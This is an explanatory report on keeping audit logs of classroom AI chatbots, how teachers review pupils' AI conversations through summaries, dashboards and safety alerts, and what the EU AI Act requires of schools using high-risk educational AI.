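### One complaint and nine fields

Suppose a nine-year-old asks the homework chatbot one evening where the playground puddle went. The software holds replies overnight, and his teacher approves them before school. Three weeks later, his mother complains that the chatbot taught him that the Sun boils puddles. The table shows a minimal record, with invented entries, and compares its fields with those that Nyaaba and colleagues list for GenAITEd Ghana.

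| Field | Invented entry | What the school can't establish without it | In GenAITEd Ghana's list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Asked Monday 18:10, released Tuesday 08:05 | Which settings were in force | Yes |
| Pseudonymous user | Pupil 0387 | Whose conversation it was | Role only |
| Model and version | Supplier's name and dated version | Whether the supplier had just changed the model | Yes |
| System prompt version | Version 6 | Whether the instructions contributed | No |
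| Retrieved passages | Textbook page 34, old worksheet | Whether a source contained the mistake | No |
| Curriculum indicator | The class's indicator on evaporation | Whether the software aimed at the wrong class | Yes |
| Output | "The Sun boils the puddle." | What the pupil read | Yes |
| Checks that fired | Source check: passed | Whether software missed the error | No |
| Teacher's action | Approved unchanged after four seconds | Whether a person saw the reply | No |

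With all nine fields, the school can find the conversation from the pupil's code and confirm that the mother is right. The log also shows that one of the reply's sources was an old worksheet with the same mistake. The software had checked the reply against its sources and passed it because the worksheet supported it, and the teacher had approved it almost at once. The school can withdraw the worksheet and search the log for every other reply that used it, so that teachers can correct the mistake with any other pupils who received one.

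A college with only GenAITEd Ghana's fields could confirm the wording, the indicator and the model, if it could still find the conversation in a system that stored history by session. It could not tell whether the error came from the model, a document or the lecturer's settings, so it would not know what to fix. It also could not find other students who had received the same mistake from the same source.

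Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that even the full record can establish only the order of events, not what caused them. The model was given the worksheet, but it might have made the mistake without it.

### Saving the prompt and the teacher's decision

Developers can easily leave the system prompt out of a log because users don't see it. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) logged a participant's draft answer every five seconds if it had changed, but did not store the system prompts. That omission may not matter for a study of how people learn, but it would matter for the mother's complaint, as it did for the 30 Colleague AI conversations that researchers could not match to a teacher's instructions.

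An audit log can keep the exact prompt with every output. *OASIS* (2026) describes a grading platform that saves a fixed copy of the marking rubric, the prompts it sent, the name of the model, the raw output and the reviewers' decisions. A school could use the same record to answer a pupil who disputes a mark.

An audit log can identify the prompt by storing its hash, a short string of fixed length computed from the text. The same text always gives the same hash, and a different text almost certainly gives a different one. The software in *Geist in the Machine* (2026), a study of simulated tutoring, records a hash of the prompt when it generates each reply. A hash takes little space, but nobody can turn it back into the prompt, so the school also has to keep one copy of each version of the prompt.

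To record the teacher's decision, the log must include both the AI's draft and the final message. The platform in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* stored every AI draft, the tutor's action and the message the pupil received. If a school keeps only the final message, a mistake the teacher made while editing looks like the model's.

An audit log must record both the AI's draft and the teacher's final version, because a summary of the edits can't replace them. *AICoFe* (2026) describes a university feedback system that reports how much of each comment came from each of three models and how much the teacher changed it. Teachers can use these figures to notice their own habits. But if a teacher changed "boils" to "evaporates", the meaning would change while the figure for the teacher's edits would barely change.

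### Why asking the model again does not settle it

The school might try to check the complaint by typing the pupil's question into the chatbot again. A correct reply would prove very little, because the software usually picks each word at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model calculates. A chatbot that says "boils" in 3% of its replies to this question would probably answer correctly ten times in a row.

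Developers can set the software to choose the most likely word every time. This removes most of the variation, though tiny rounding differences between the supplier's computers can still change the choice when two words are almost equally likely. The model may also have changed since the response was logged, and Syed notes that suppliers often update models without a detailed list of changes. A log entry can accurately record the version used, but the school can't rerun that version once the supplier has withdrawn it.

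The log therefore has to store the reply itself. While the old version is still available, the school can also test a possible cause by resending the logged prompt, for example 100 times with the worksheet and 100 times without it. If the error appeared in 60 replies with the worksheet and two without, the worksheet would almost certainly be the cause.

The model name in the log is only what the supplier reported. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a way to check it. The supplier publishes a hash of the model it claims to run, and its server records the numbers used to choose each word. Auditors send ordinary-looking queries, then reveal who they are and demand proof that the replies came from the promised model. A single school could not do this alone, but a regulator or a group of schools might.

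A school has more control if it runs the model itself, as with the tutor that Stacchio and colleagues designed for ordinary computers on school premises. The school can keep the exact model file and, with the same software, settings and machine, has a good chance of reproducing an old answer.

### Chaining the entries together

A parent who complains may not trust a record that the school or its supplier could have edited afterwards. The first protection is append-only storage, which lets people add entries but not change or delete them. A correction becomes a new entry and the original stays. But whoever controls the database may be able to switch that rule off.

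Hash chaining makes such changes detectable. Each entry contains the previous entry's hash, and the software calculates the entry's own hash from its contents and that earlier hash. The hashes here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Contents | Hash of the entry before | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The pupil asks where the puddle went | None | 7c2e |
| 2 | The model drafts "The Sun boils the puddle" | 7c2e | b91a |
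| 3 | The teacher approves the draft | b91a | 04df |

If someone later changes "boils" to "dries" in entry 2, the entry's hash changes too, perhaps to 5e60, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, b91a. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. To hide the change, the person would have to recalculate entry 3 and every entry after it.

In a hash chain, each log entry holds the hash of the entry before it, so that later changes can be detected. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a chain by tampering with a simulated log of 10,000 entries at ten places. The chain alone exposed every reordering, and edits and deletions at nine of the ten places. It missed changes to the last entry, because no later entry held its hash. Sealing the entries in batches of 100 exposed those changes too. Neither method exposed a second version of the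 log with its own consistent chain, so someone with full control of the log could still replace it undetected.

They caught the second version only by comparing it with hashes they had already published on a blockchain, a public record that no single party controls. They estimate that this costs about $2.30 per 100,000 entries at the fees they assumed. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage enough for internal audits.

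The school or its supplier keeps the log, so a complaint against the school calls for an outside check on it. A cheaper safeguard than a blockchain might be for the software to email each day's final hash to someone outside, such as the local authority. If anyone later rewrote that day's entries, the new hash chain would not match the emailed hash. Changes made before the email was sent would go undetected.

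Nakrani (2026) reports in *AuditWeave* that his own software caught every change he planted in 2,000 random trials. That result follows from how hash chains work, so it mainly confirms that he wrote the program correctly.

An unbroken chain does not prove that the entries are true or that the log is complete. If an approval gate releases replies automatically after a minute and records them as "approved by teacher", the chain will protect those false entries as well as any others. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their recorder protects the events it receives but can't guarantee that it receives all of them. If a supplier's software never logged the source check, or the pupil asked his question on a phone, the chain would still be intact.

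### Formats that other software can read

A school that uses several AI tools may want to search their records together, and the Experience API (xAPI) is a common format for this. Dublin Core's *Experience API* explains that xAPI describes each event as a statement with an actor, a verb and an object, such as "pupil 0387 asked the puddle chatbot". Software sends these statements to a database called a learning record store.

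The format came from a US government programme and became a formal standard in October 2023 (ADL Initiative, *xAPI Officially Becomes a Published IEEE Standard*, 2023). IEEE, the engineers' association that published the standard, has since issued the same specification as an international standard (IEEE, 2025). Caliper Analytics, from 1EdTech, also records who did what to which object, and it defines sets of events for activities such as reading and taking a test.

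*10 years of xAPI*, a blog post from a company that works with the format, describes getting data out of learning software as xAPI's main success and credits this partly to the rule that nobody may change a statement once it exists. The rule depends on software following it, so it does not replace a hash chain.

Both formats are older than today's chatbots, and a developer can follow either and still leave out important information. *AI-driven formative assessment and adaptive learning in data-science education* (2025) describes a university course whose staff converted chatbot conversations into xAPI statements and uploaded them to a record store. Converting a chat log makes it easier to move and search, but cannot add the system prompt version or a list of passages if the chatbot never saved them. A developer can record these in extra fields, but schools would have to agree on the field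 names before they could compare two products.

### How long to keep records, and who can read them

If a product deletes conversations after 14 days, the school can't check what was said when a mother complains three weeks later. Keeping everything for years would avoid this, but it would also preserve sensitive messages, such as another pupil writing that they don't want to go home. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing as little personal content as possible and preferring details such as times and versions to full text. Their sample software stores a hash of each reply and, optionally, a short preview.

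A hash alone would not have been enough for this complaint, because the school could not have read the reply from it. The school could have hashed the mother's copy to confirm that it was exact, but one missing comma would have made the two hashes differ. A reasonable compromise, subject to the law, might be to keep the full text until the end of the following term and the other fields for longer.

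Deleting an entry from a hash-chained log breaks the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues keep the text outside the chain in encrypted form and store only its hash in the chain. Destroying the encryption key makes the text unreadable and leaves the chain intact. But their software derives each entry's key from a key for the whole batch, so the text stays recoverable while the batch key exists. They leave open whether destroying keys counts as erasure under European data protection law. The same design lets a school give an investigator the keys to three entries out of a thousand without exposing the rest.

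Microsoft offers a product, Purview, that logs use of its Copilot assistant. Tools like that serve an organisation's administrators, so a classroom teacher would probably have to ask someone else to search them. There seems to be no public comparison of retention periods and export rights across the classroom AI products now on sale. A school has to ask each supplier, and get the answers into the contract:

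- How long do you keep conversations, system prompts, retrieved passages and approvals? Does anything disappear when a teacher deletes an activity?
- Who at the school can search and export them, and in what format?
- Does the log record who has read or exported a pupil's conversation?
- What does the company that supplies the model keep, and for how long?
- What happens to the records when the contract ends?

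Teachers who draft worksheets in a general chatbot often have no audit log. Washington and Lee University's *A Framework for AI Transparency*, based on an article in *EDUCAUSE Review*, suggests matching the record to how much the AI contributed. A lecturer who only brainstormed with AI keeps nothing, one who used it to draft quiz questions saves the raw output before editing it, and one who used it to write most of the material saves all the prompts and replies. A schoolteacher could do the same, but because she could edit these files later, they are better as a memory aid than as evidence in a dispute.

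### Scoring a conversation with LLMography

Some researchers want to measure the human part of a conversation as well as preserve it. Bousmah (2026), in *LLMography*, proposes documenting work with a language model much as a bibliography documents reading. His prototype takes a conversation, and an OpenAI model scores it from 0 to 100 on several indicators:

- **Prompt quality:** how clear and specific the user's requests were.
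- **Human direction:** how far the user steered the work.
- **Auditability:** how well someone could check the process afterwards.
- **Final output traceability:** how well the finished work can be followed back to the conversation.

The model also rates privacy risk and dependency on AI, and assigns a label from A (minimal AI assistance) to D (work that the AI dominated), or E if the conversation is too hard to trace.

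Bousmah tried this on conversations from 19 final-year engineering students who volunteered. Average scores were 81.9 for prompt quality, 86.8 for human direction, 72.8 for auditability and 77.1 for traceability. Fourteen conversations got label C (co-produced by human and AI), and none got D or E.

These scores are weak evidence that the students were in charge, because nobody compared them with human readers' judgements. Individual results also look inconsistent. One single-turn conversation scored 10 for auditability and 0 for traceability, but the model labelled it A instead of E. Another single-turn conversation scored 90 and 100. Bousmah also applied the framework to his own use of ChatGPT in working on the paper, and it gave him a score of 94 for human direction.

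The prototype reads only the chat log, so it can't recover a missing system prompt or source passage. By default, it also doesn't keep the conversation after scoring it. If a pupil objected to her score, a teacher who had only "human direction: 85" would have no way to check it. The scores might still help a teacher start a conversation with a pupil about how the pupil used AI, as long as the teacher can read the chat. Bousmah says the framework should not be used to punish students.

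### Letting outsiders inspect the system

A log covers only the questions that pupils asked, and the school usually depends on the supplier for it. Syed's proposed standard for educational AI, TEAS, therefore makes "auditability" a separate requirement. A school or education authority should be able to examine what a system teaches, what sources it uses, how it makes teaching decisions and whether it is biased. Independent third parties must be able to do this without relying on the supplier's screens and figures. Syed compares this with the approval of textbooks and medical devices.

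Another of his requirements, stability, also concerns the problem of repeating an answer. He wants a system to explain core knowledge consistently across days, prompt wordings and system versions. Explanations of the puddle could use different words, but all of them should say that the water evaporates without boiling. He does not explain how developers could guarantee that. They could, for example, store approved explanations of key terms and show those instead of generating new ones.

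TEAS does not yet have tests or pass marks, which Syed lists as future work. He concedes that suppliers keep their training data secret, so an inspector could not examine everything the standard asks for. An inspector could still check a tool from outside by asking it the same 50 questions about evaporation every term and comparing the answers with the curriculum. She should use ordinary pupil accounts, because a supplier that recognised an inspector could give her a better model than the one pupils get.

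## How teachers read pupils' AI conversations

Reading pupils' AI conversations can take a teacher several hours a week. In the 12 Washington State districts that Esbenshade and colleagues studied, the average class has 26 pupils. If a secondary teacher has five classes of that size and each pupil holds one conversation a week, she has 130 chat logs to read. At two minutes each, that takes 4 hours and 20 minutes.

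Suppliers offer several ways to follow a class in less time. The last column of the table gives an invented example of each for the puddle lesson.

| Tool | What the teacher sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Every message | A pupil's guess that the water soaked into the tarmac, and the hints that followed |
| Conversation summary | A few sentences about one chat | "Explained evaporation after two hints" |
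| Class-wide list | Common questions and confusions | "Nine pupils think the Sun boils the water" |
| Live dashboard | Each pupil's progress during the lesson | A pupil who has had three hints and written nothing |
| Safety alert | A notice about one worrying message | A pupil who wrote that she did not want to go home |

Software determines what the teacher sees in every format except the transcript. Teachers in the workshops run by Riahi and colleagues still preferred these other formats. One said that a flag would be "our go-to", so that she would not have to check each conversation. Others wanted summaries, with the option of opening a pupil's chat when something looked wrong.

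### How often teachers open the logs

There seems to be no published figure for how many pupil conversations teachers open, although a supplier could easily count them. Indirect evidence suggests the number is small. Esbenshade and colleagues found that teachers who used Colleague AI between September and December 2025 spent an average of 3.7 hours on it, or about 13 minutes a week, mostly on lesson planning. This counts the time between a teacher's first and last use of an AI feature in each session, so it may miss some time spent reading logs.

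Government Technology, a US news outlet, reports a similar pattern at SchoolAI, another classroom platform. Teachers who used it only occasionally often spent much of that time on chatbots for pupils, but the heaviest users spent over 80% of their time on lesson generators, grading aids and other tools for teachers.

A school could ask its supplier what share of pupils' AI conversations teachers opened each month. If teachers opened 1%, the school should not tell parents that teachers "review" pupils' chats.

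### Testing summaries in Colleague AI classrooms

The best evidence on summaries comes from a spring 2025 pilot described in *AI as a Teaching Partner*. For seven weeks, 21 teachers used Colleague AI's tools with more than 600 pupils in grades 6 to 12. They reviewed over 140 summaries of single conversations and answered yes, partially or no on whether each was accurate, relevant, complete, clear and useful.

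Half of the summaries got a "yes" on all five qualities, and only four got a "no" on more than one. Summaries got a "yes" for clarity 90% of the time, and for each of the other four qualities, including accuracy, about two-thirds of the time. At that rate, about ten of the 30 summaries for a class would contain at least a minor inaccuracy, and all but a few would be easy to read, so a teacher can't use clear writing to pick out the accurate ones.

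Judging completeness also requires reading the original conversation, so these ratings depend on how well the teachers read it. Four of the nine people who wrote the study work for Colleague AI, and the researchers paid the teachers for their time.

Thirteen teachers also rated reports that combined many conversations, either for a whole class or for one pupil over time.

| | Class reports | Individual reports |
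|---|---|---|
| Number of ratings | 15 | 124 |
| Completely accurate | 53% | 66% |
| Mostly or completely matched the teacher's own view | 72% | 64% |

The reported 100% of respondents who found the class reports factually accurate includes the 47% who answered "partly accurate". The class figures are also rough because they are based on only 15 ratings.

Teachers found the lists of common questions the most helpful part. In interviews, they said they used the lists to decide what to reteach, where to add an example and which skills to practise. This is plausible, since a teacher who learns that nine pupils think the Sun boils puddles has a specific mistake to address the next day. But the researchers relied on teachers' accounts and platform records, and did not watch lessons or measure whether the reteaching worked.

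The platform could also feed the reports into its lesson generator. Only about 20% of the ten teachers who rated this feature thought it improved the lesson plans. Most wanted further work on it before it applied to all their AI chats.

### What a summary can leave out

Pilot teachers reported that summaries handled frustration badly and were less informative when a pupil had written very little. Teachers most need to know about pupils like the one who types "idk" three times and gives up, but the summariser has almost no text from which to tell whether that pupil is bored, stuck or upset.

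The individual reports had a different fault. They tended to describe some curious pupils, who spent their conversations testing what the AI could do, as less engaged and in need of extra help. In the puddle lesson, a pupil who asked whether a puddle would dry on the Moon might get the same label. A teacher who knows the pupil will ignore it, but a substitute or next year's teacher may not.

An accurate summary can also fail to show whether the pupil or the chatbot did the reasoning. "The pupil explained that the water evaporated" is true of a pupil who worked it out from her chalk lines and of one who repeated the chatbot's last hint. The summary could show the difference by quoting the pupil's first guess and the message in which she changed her mind. Each statement could also link to the messages it came from.

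The most serious omission from a summary would be a pupil's remark about not wanting to go home. It might be one line in a conversation of 20 messages, and a model summarising what the pupil learned about evaporation could reasonably leave it out as off topic. Searching separately for such remarks is safer than relying on the learning summary to include them.

### Summaries in place of the chats

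Some researchers want the summary to replace the transcript. Ma, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions*, built a prototype called MRDash for university programming courses. It works in four steps:

1. The student asks a tutoring AI for help.
2. A filter removes sensitive information before the software stores the conversation.
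3. When the session ends, a second AI sorts the student's messages into planning, monitoring (such as looking for errors) and improving a solution. It also writes a short summary and lists possible risks, such as asking for direct answers.
4. The instructor sees this report, and the prototype offers no way to open the conversation.

Ma and colleagues loaded the tool with 230 sessions from a class of 22 students and invited six instructors and eight students to try it for about half an hour. The instructors gave it an average of 4.67 out of 5 for saving time and 4.00 for trustworthiness. Since they couldn't see the conversations, their trust is weak evidence that the reports were right. One instructor asked for an option to inspect the details for students at risk.

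On average, the students rated their comfort with what the dashboard shared at 4.25. They were happy for teachers to see which concepts they found hard, but one wanted "immature ideas or incorrect hypotheses" to stay private. Another did not want to share how many questions they had asked, in case a teacher thought it was too many. MRDash displays each student's number of sessions and the number of messages in each, so it reveals the kind of information that student wanted to keep private, even without showing the text of the chat.

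Software that removes private details before anyone sees them could also remove a child's remark about home that signals a safety concern. A school tool would have to check for safety concerns before filtering, so some part of the system must process all the unfiltered text.

### Watching during the lesson

A summary written after the lesson comes too late to help a pupil who is stuck during it. *ClassAid* (2026) describes a live dashboard for programming classes, with a card for each student that the instructor can open for more detail. One alert appears when a student gives the AI's feedback three "dislikes" within a task, which suggests the help doesn't suit them. The instructor can dismiss an alert after dealing with it, and can also change how the AI behaves for the whole class at once.

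*AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026) cites work by Holstein and colleagues in which giving teachers timely information about their pupils led to measurable learning gains. Dashboards that provide this information traditionally report progress, struggle and engagement. Exercise software can derive these from right and wrong answers, but a conversation about puddles, for example, often has no right or wrong answers to count. A dashboard for chats therefore has to infer these measures, and risks mislabelling a curious pupil.

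In the Colleague AI pilot, classes went better when teachers walked round the room while pupils talked to the AI. Where teachers were less involved, pupils were more likely to treat the AI as entertainment. A teacher who spent the lesson at her desk watching a dashboard could lose some of the benefit of walking round.

### Marking the conversation

Teachers have a stronger reason to read a transcript when it is the work they are marking. *LLteacher* (Furfaro and Mosciatti, 2025) describes a homework tool for a university statistics course. The instructor enters a problem and its solution. The student works through the problem in conversation with OpenAI's GPT-5, which has the solution and instructions never to reveal it. The instructor marks the homework by reading the whole conversation.

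In one assignment, students discover the bootstrap, a way of estimating uncertainty by resampling data, before the lecture on it. A written answer would show only whether they succeeded, while the conversation with the AI also includes their mistakes along the way. Furfaro and Mosciatti illustrate the tool with simulated conversations, which do not show how real students behave.

The claim that instructors can easily spot students who try to get round the process seems optimistic, because a student can work out polished replies with another chatbot and type them in. A few spoken questions afterwards would be a better check.

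Long conversations also take too long to mark. EdSurge's *A New Classroom Use for Artificial Intelligence* reports that Mike Kentz, a former teacher who argues for marking chats, caps them at around ten messages. At ten seconds a message, a class of 30 would take 50 minutes. He builds the marking criteria with students by comparing a strong chat with a poor one. For the puddle lesson, a class might arrive at something like this:

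| Criterion | Poor chat | Strong chat |
|---|---|---|
| Uses what she saw | Asks why puddles dry | Reports that the chalk lines moved faster once the Sun came out |
| Responds to hints | Types "idk" until the chatbot gives up | Changes her idea after a question about washing on a line |
| Checks the chatbot | Accepts every statement | Asks how the Sun could boil a puddle that feels cold |

A model could apply the criteria, but pilot teachers found that Colleague AI's marks for written work were inconsistent. It sometimes used different point scales for different pupils, or took off marks for things the task had not asked for. Teachers valued its written comments more than its scores. A model could reasonably draft comments on a chat, and the teacher could give the mark.

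Marking gives pupils a reason to take the chatbot seriously, which many in the Khanmigo trial lacked, but they may then perform for the marker. Furfaro and Mosciatti want students to make mistakes in the chat without losing marks, but a student who knows that the instructor will read every line may not believe that mistakes won't count. A fair compromise would be to mark only one short conversation that the pupil chooses.

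### Why most safety alerts are false

Safety alerts are meant to catch rare events. Suppose pupils hold 1,000 conversations, and five of them contain a real concern, such as a sign of abuse. Suppose also that a detector catches 80% of the real concerns and wrongly flags 2% of the other conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real concern | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| No concern | 20 | 975 | 995 |
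| Total | 24 | 976 | 1,000 |

Only four of the 24 alerts, or one in six, are real. A supplier could still truthfully advertise this detector as about 98% accurate, because it classifies 979 of the 1,000 conversations correctly, but most of those are conversations in which nothing was wrong.

The share of alerts that are false rises as serious concerns become rarer. If one conversation in 1,000 were serious, the same detector would still raise about 20 false alerts per 1,000 conversations and would have an 80% chance of catching the serious one. That is about 25 false alerts for every real one.

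Making the detector more sensitive would also create more follow-up work. If it caught all five concerns but wrongly flagged 5% of the other conversations, it would raise about 55 alerts. At ten minutes each, following them up would take over nine hours, compared with four hours for the original 24. The concern that the original detector missed is also hard to find by hand, because someone who read 100 of the 976 unflagged conversations would have only about a one in ten chance of finding it.

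### Alerts in real schools

Securly, a company that filters and monitors pupils' internet use, flagged about 2% of nearly 1.2 million AI interactions as possible signs of violence, cyberbullying or self-harm. Klein (2026), in *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology*, reports that the interactions came from more than 1,300 US districts between December 2025 and February 2026. The more than 24,000 flags average about 18 per district over nearly 12 weeks. A district could look into that many, but large districts would have far more.

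Klein gives no figure for how many flags were real. Securly flagged 0.4% of web searches, a fifth of the rate for AI. Pupils may tell a chatbot things they wouldn't type into a search box, or the newer detector may raise more false alarms. Securly's chief executive said it was too early to explain the difference.

Someone has to decide how to respond to each alert. EdSurge's *With Teens Comfortable Confiding in AI, Should Schools Embrace It* (2026) describes how Brittani Phillips, a school counsellor in Florida, received a "severe" alert about an eighth grader at around 7 p.m. The alert came from Alongside, a mental health chatbot that pupils use outside school hours. She spent the evening on the phone to the boy's mother and called the police. He is now in ninth grade, and Phillips believes the episode built trust with the family.

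By February, Phillips had received 19 severe alerts that school year, some about the same pupils, from 393 active users. Some alerts were false, because boys occasionally typed made-up claims of abuse to see whether anyone was listening. She can't tell which ones are false until she checks, and a pupil who jokes about abuse once may later mean it.

Detectors also miss things. Testers from Common Sense Media set up teenage accounts on ChatGPT for Teens and linked them to parents' accounts that should receive alerts. WHYY's *Report says new ChatGPT teen mode poses 'unacceptable risk' to youth safety* reports that no alert reached the parents, even after up to an hour of explicit talk about self-harm. *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (Klein, 2026) describes the problem as a failure to send alerts promptly. OpenAI disputes the testing and says it may have taken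 place before all the parental controls were active.

A school can run the same kind of test on its own product. Staff could write ten worrying conversations, enter them from test accounts and record how long each alert takes. If the detector misses one concern in five, there is about a 90% chance that it will miss at least one of the ten.

### Who else can read the logs

Teachers are often not the main readers of pupils' AI conversations. O'Daffer and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, examined the websites of 14 companies that monitor pupils online. Ten advertised automatic flagging by AI, but only six mentioned a team of people who review the flags. Twelve monitored pupils around the clock, in and out of school. Two offered to respond to crises themselves, including by contacting the police at their own discretion. These are the companies' own descriptions, and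 O'Daffer and Bloss found little research on whether the services work.

Human reviewers would spare a school some of the 20 false alerts in the example, but strangers would then read pupils' most private messages, including those of the 20 who had nothing wrong.

Removing names gives pupils only limited privacy. Securly's *1.2 Million Student AI Conversations in 80 Days* states that the data it analysed contained no personally identifiable information. But in two of the most troubling cases that Klein describes, Securly "unmasked" the pupil and told district officials. That was surely right, but it means that pupils were never fully anonymous to the system.

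### Jordan, the chatbot in Dayton

NPR reports that Dayton Public Schools in Ohio tried a chatbot called Jordan, built to draw out pupils' feelings, for a few weeks last school year. A small group of pupils used it at an alternative school for those who might otherwise be suspended or expelled. Administrators designed it with SchoolAI and an outside consultant. The district paid SchoolAI $72,600 that year for several AI tools, including Jordan.

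Jordan plays a gloomy teenager who asks pupils for advice, then grades their replies for engagement and authenticity. District leaders hoped that pupils would open up about their lives outside school and that therapists and other staff could use what the pupils shared. Administrators said they had told families and pupils that school employees, an external evaluator and SchoolAI staff could view the logs.

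Pupils may forget a notice shown at the start. One sophomore told NPR that he had built "a little relationship" with Jordan and thought of it as texting somebody. He said that he had nobody to talk to at home, and that answering Jordan each morning had helped him with his problems. He may well have benefited, but he was confiding in a character whose purpose was to collect information for adults. Grading his replies for authenticity also rewards him for revealing more.

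The consultant was Mike Kentz, apparently the same person who argues for marking chats. He thought the logs and the feedback from pupils and staff justified more testing, but not use across the district. He told NPR that whenever he tried to measure success concretely, "I can only get as far as perception." The evidence therefore can't show whether pupils were better off, or whether staff who read the logs helped anyone sooner. The district has renewed its SchoolAI contract for $78,650.

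### Do pupils ask less when someone is watching?

Ma and colleagues cite earlier research in which students who felt watched became less willing to ask questions, but they did not measure this effect. Their students' high comfort ratings are weak evidence against it, because the sessions came from an earlier class with the names replaced, so no student had to imagine their own teacher reading a foolish question under their name.

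The Securly data show that some pupils type very personal things even on monitored school systems, but not how many pupils kept quiet or went elsewhere. On those systems, 42% of AI interactions were with ChatGPT and 28% with Securly's own school chatbot, so much of pupils' AI use already happens outside tools made for schools. Many pupils also switch to personal devices when a school blocks a site, and monitoring could plausibly have the same effect.

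Researchers could test whether pupils ask fewer questions when teachers can read full transcripts. They would randomly assign classes so that teachers saw full transcripts, summaries only, or just a class-wide list, and tell pupils truthfully which applied. They would then compare how many questions pupils asked and how often they admitted to being confused. They could also use an anonymous survey to measure how often pupils used another chatbot. If pupils asked as many questions when teachers saw transcripts as when teachers saw only the class-wide list, the main objection to transcripts would be much weaker.

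### The case for and against monitoring

The main argument for monitoring is safety. A pupil may tell a chatbot something she has told no adult, and a school that provides the chatbot has some responsibility for what happens next. Phillips' evening with the boy's mother would probably not have happened without the alert. Monitoring also helps with teaching, since a teacher who never reads the conversations can't tell whether the chatbot is giving away answers.

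Most alerts are probably false, and a false one can lead to police visiting a family's home. O'Daffer and Bloss conclude that pupils who have only a school device are monitored more than those with their own, and that biased software may flag pupils from marginalised groups more often. One teacher in Riahi and colleagues' workshops warned that parents might not want teachers "watching what my kid's doing at all times".

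Planning lessons requires much less intrusion into pupils' conversations than keeping pupils safe. An anonymous list of the class's common confusions gives a teacher most of what she needs to plan the next lesson. Safety alerts require software to scan every message, but only a trained person, such as a counsellor, needs to see the flagged ones. A teacher should open a full transcript only when she has a reason, such as a complaint, an alert or a chat that pupils know she will mark. The audit log can record who opened it. The law may set tighter limits.

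Round-the-clock alerts also need someone to answer them. Phillips happened to check her phone at 7 p.m. A school that can't staff its alerts in the evening should tell pupils and parents, because a pupil who believes an adult is listening may not look for help anywhere else.

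## What laws and official standards require

Most measures that keep teachers in control of classroom AI are voluntary. The main exception will be in the European Union, where, from 2 December 2027, schools that use AI to help grade pupils will have to put trained people in charge of it and keep its logs for at least six months. England's detailed standards are guidance, written mainly for suppliers. US schools depend mostly on district rules and contracts.

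### Which school uses the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the harm they could do. Its list of high-risk uses is in Annex III, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces from the official text. Four of the uses are in education:

- deciding who gets into a school or course, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a pupil's learning
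- assessing what level of education someone should receive or will be able to access
- monitoring tests for prohibited behaviour, such as cheating

A tool used for one of these purposes can still avoid the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only tidies up work a person has already done. The European Commission's page of examples, *Education and vocational training*, includes a tool that checks a teacher's exam for ambiguous wording. The supplier must document why it thinks the exception applies and register the system. The exception never applies to a tool that profiles people, which broadly means using personal data to judge or predict something about them.

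The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk because it doesn't change the system's purpose. A teacher who reads and confirms every suggested grade is therefore still using a high-risk system, and her check is part of what the law requires.

### Why a tutoring chatbot may escape the list

The puddle chatbot probably falls outside Annex III because it gives hints and does not mark work. A tool that drafts worksheets probably does too. In the Commission's examples, whether a tool is high-risk depends mostly on whether its output affects a grade. A pronunciation tool that only the learner uses is not high-risk, and neither is a learning companion that adapts materials for pupils with dyslexia or autism and informs their teacher's lessons. But a learning assistant that reports on each pupil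 at the end of a unit is high-risk if the teacher uses those reports to decide grades.

A school can therefore make a chatbot high-risk without changing its software. If the teacher had the puddle chatbot grade each conversation, and the grades counted towards the year's result, the high-risk rules would apply. The school might also take on the supplier's heavier duties, because the Act can treat an organisation that repurposes a system this way as its provider.

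AI tutors that choose each pupil's next exercise are harder to classify. They evaluate what the pupil has learned and use the result to steer her learning, which is close to the wording of Annex III. The Commission nevertheless puts its example of an adaptive learning companion outside the high-risk list, because the supplier does not intend it to assess learning or determine grades. The Commission's examples are not binding, and a court might read the law more broadly. The deadline for the Commission's classification guidelines was 2 February 2026, and it published a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), that May. A supplier of an adaptive tutor would be wise to prepare for either reading.

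### What a school must do with a high-risk system

In the Act's terms, the supplier is usually the provider and the school is the deployer. The text of the deployer's duties is in the European Commission's *Article 26*. A school will have to:

- use the system according to the supplier's instructions
- assign people to oversee it who have the competence, training, authority and support to do so
- monitor how it works, and suspend it and report it if it may present a serious risk
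- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise
- tell pupils when it uses the system to make decisions about them or to help make them

Schools that are public bodies or provide a public service must also assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. Suppliers must keep the logs they control and design the system so that the people overseeing it can disregard its output or stop it. The Act also requires suppliers to help those people stay aware of automation bias.

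Article 26 does not require a teacher to read every grade, and it does not limit how many pupils one person may oversee. A school could name a trained teacher as overseer and give her 300 grades to confirm in an evening. She could fairly argue that this denies her the "necessary support" the Act requires, but a regulator or court would have to decide what that phrase means.

Six months of logs would cover a complaint that arrives after three weeks, like the one about the boiling puddle. However, the Act specifies the minimum contents of logs only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A grading tool's log might therefore meet the six-month rule without including the version of the marking instructions that the model received.

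For most of these duties, a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. People can also ask for an explanation of individual decisions based on a high-risk system, and a school without good records would struggle to give one.

### Why the date moved, and what applies already

In July 2026, the European Union amended the AI Act and postponed its high-risk rules for education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and had since published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The law firm directory Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies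 not to expect another extension, because the new dates do not depend on the standards being finished.

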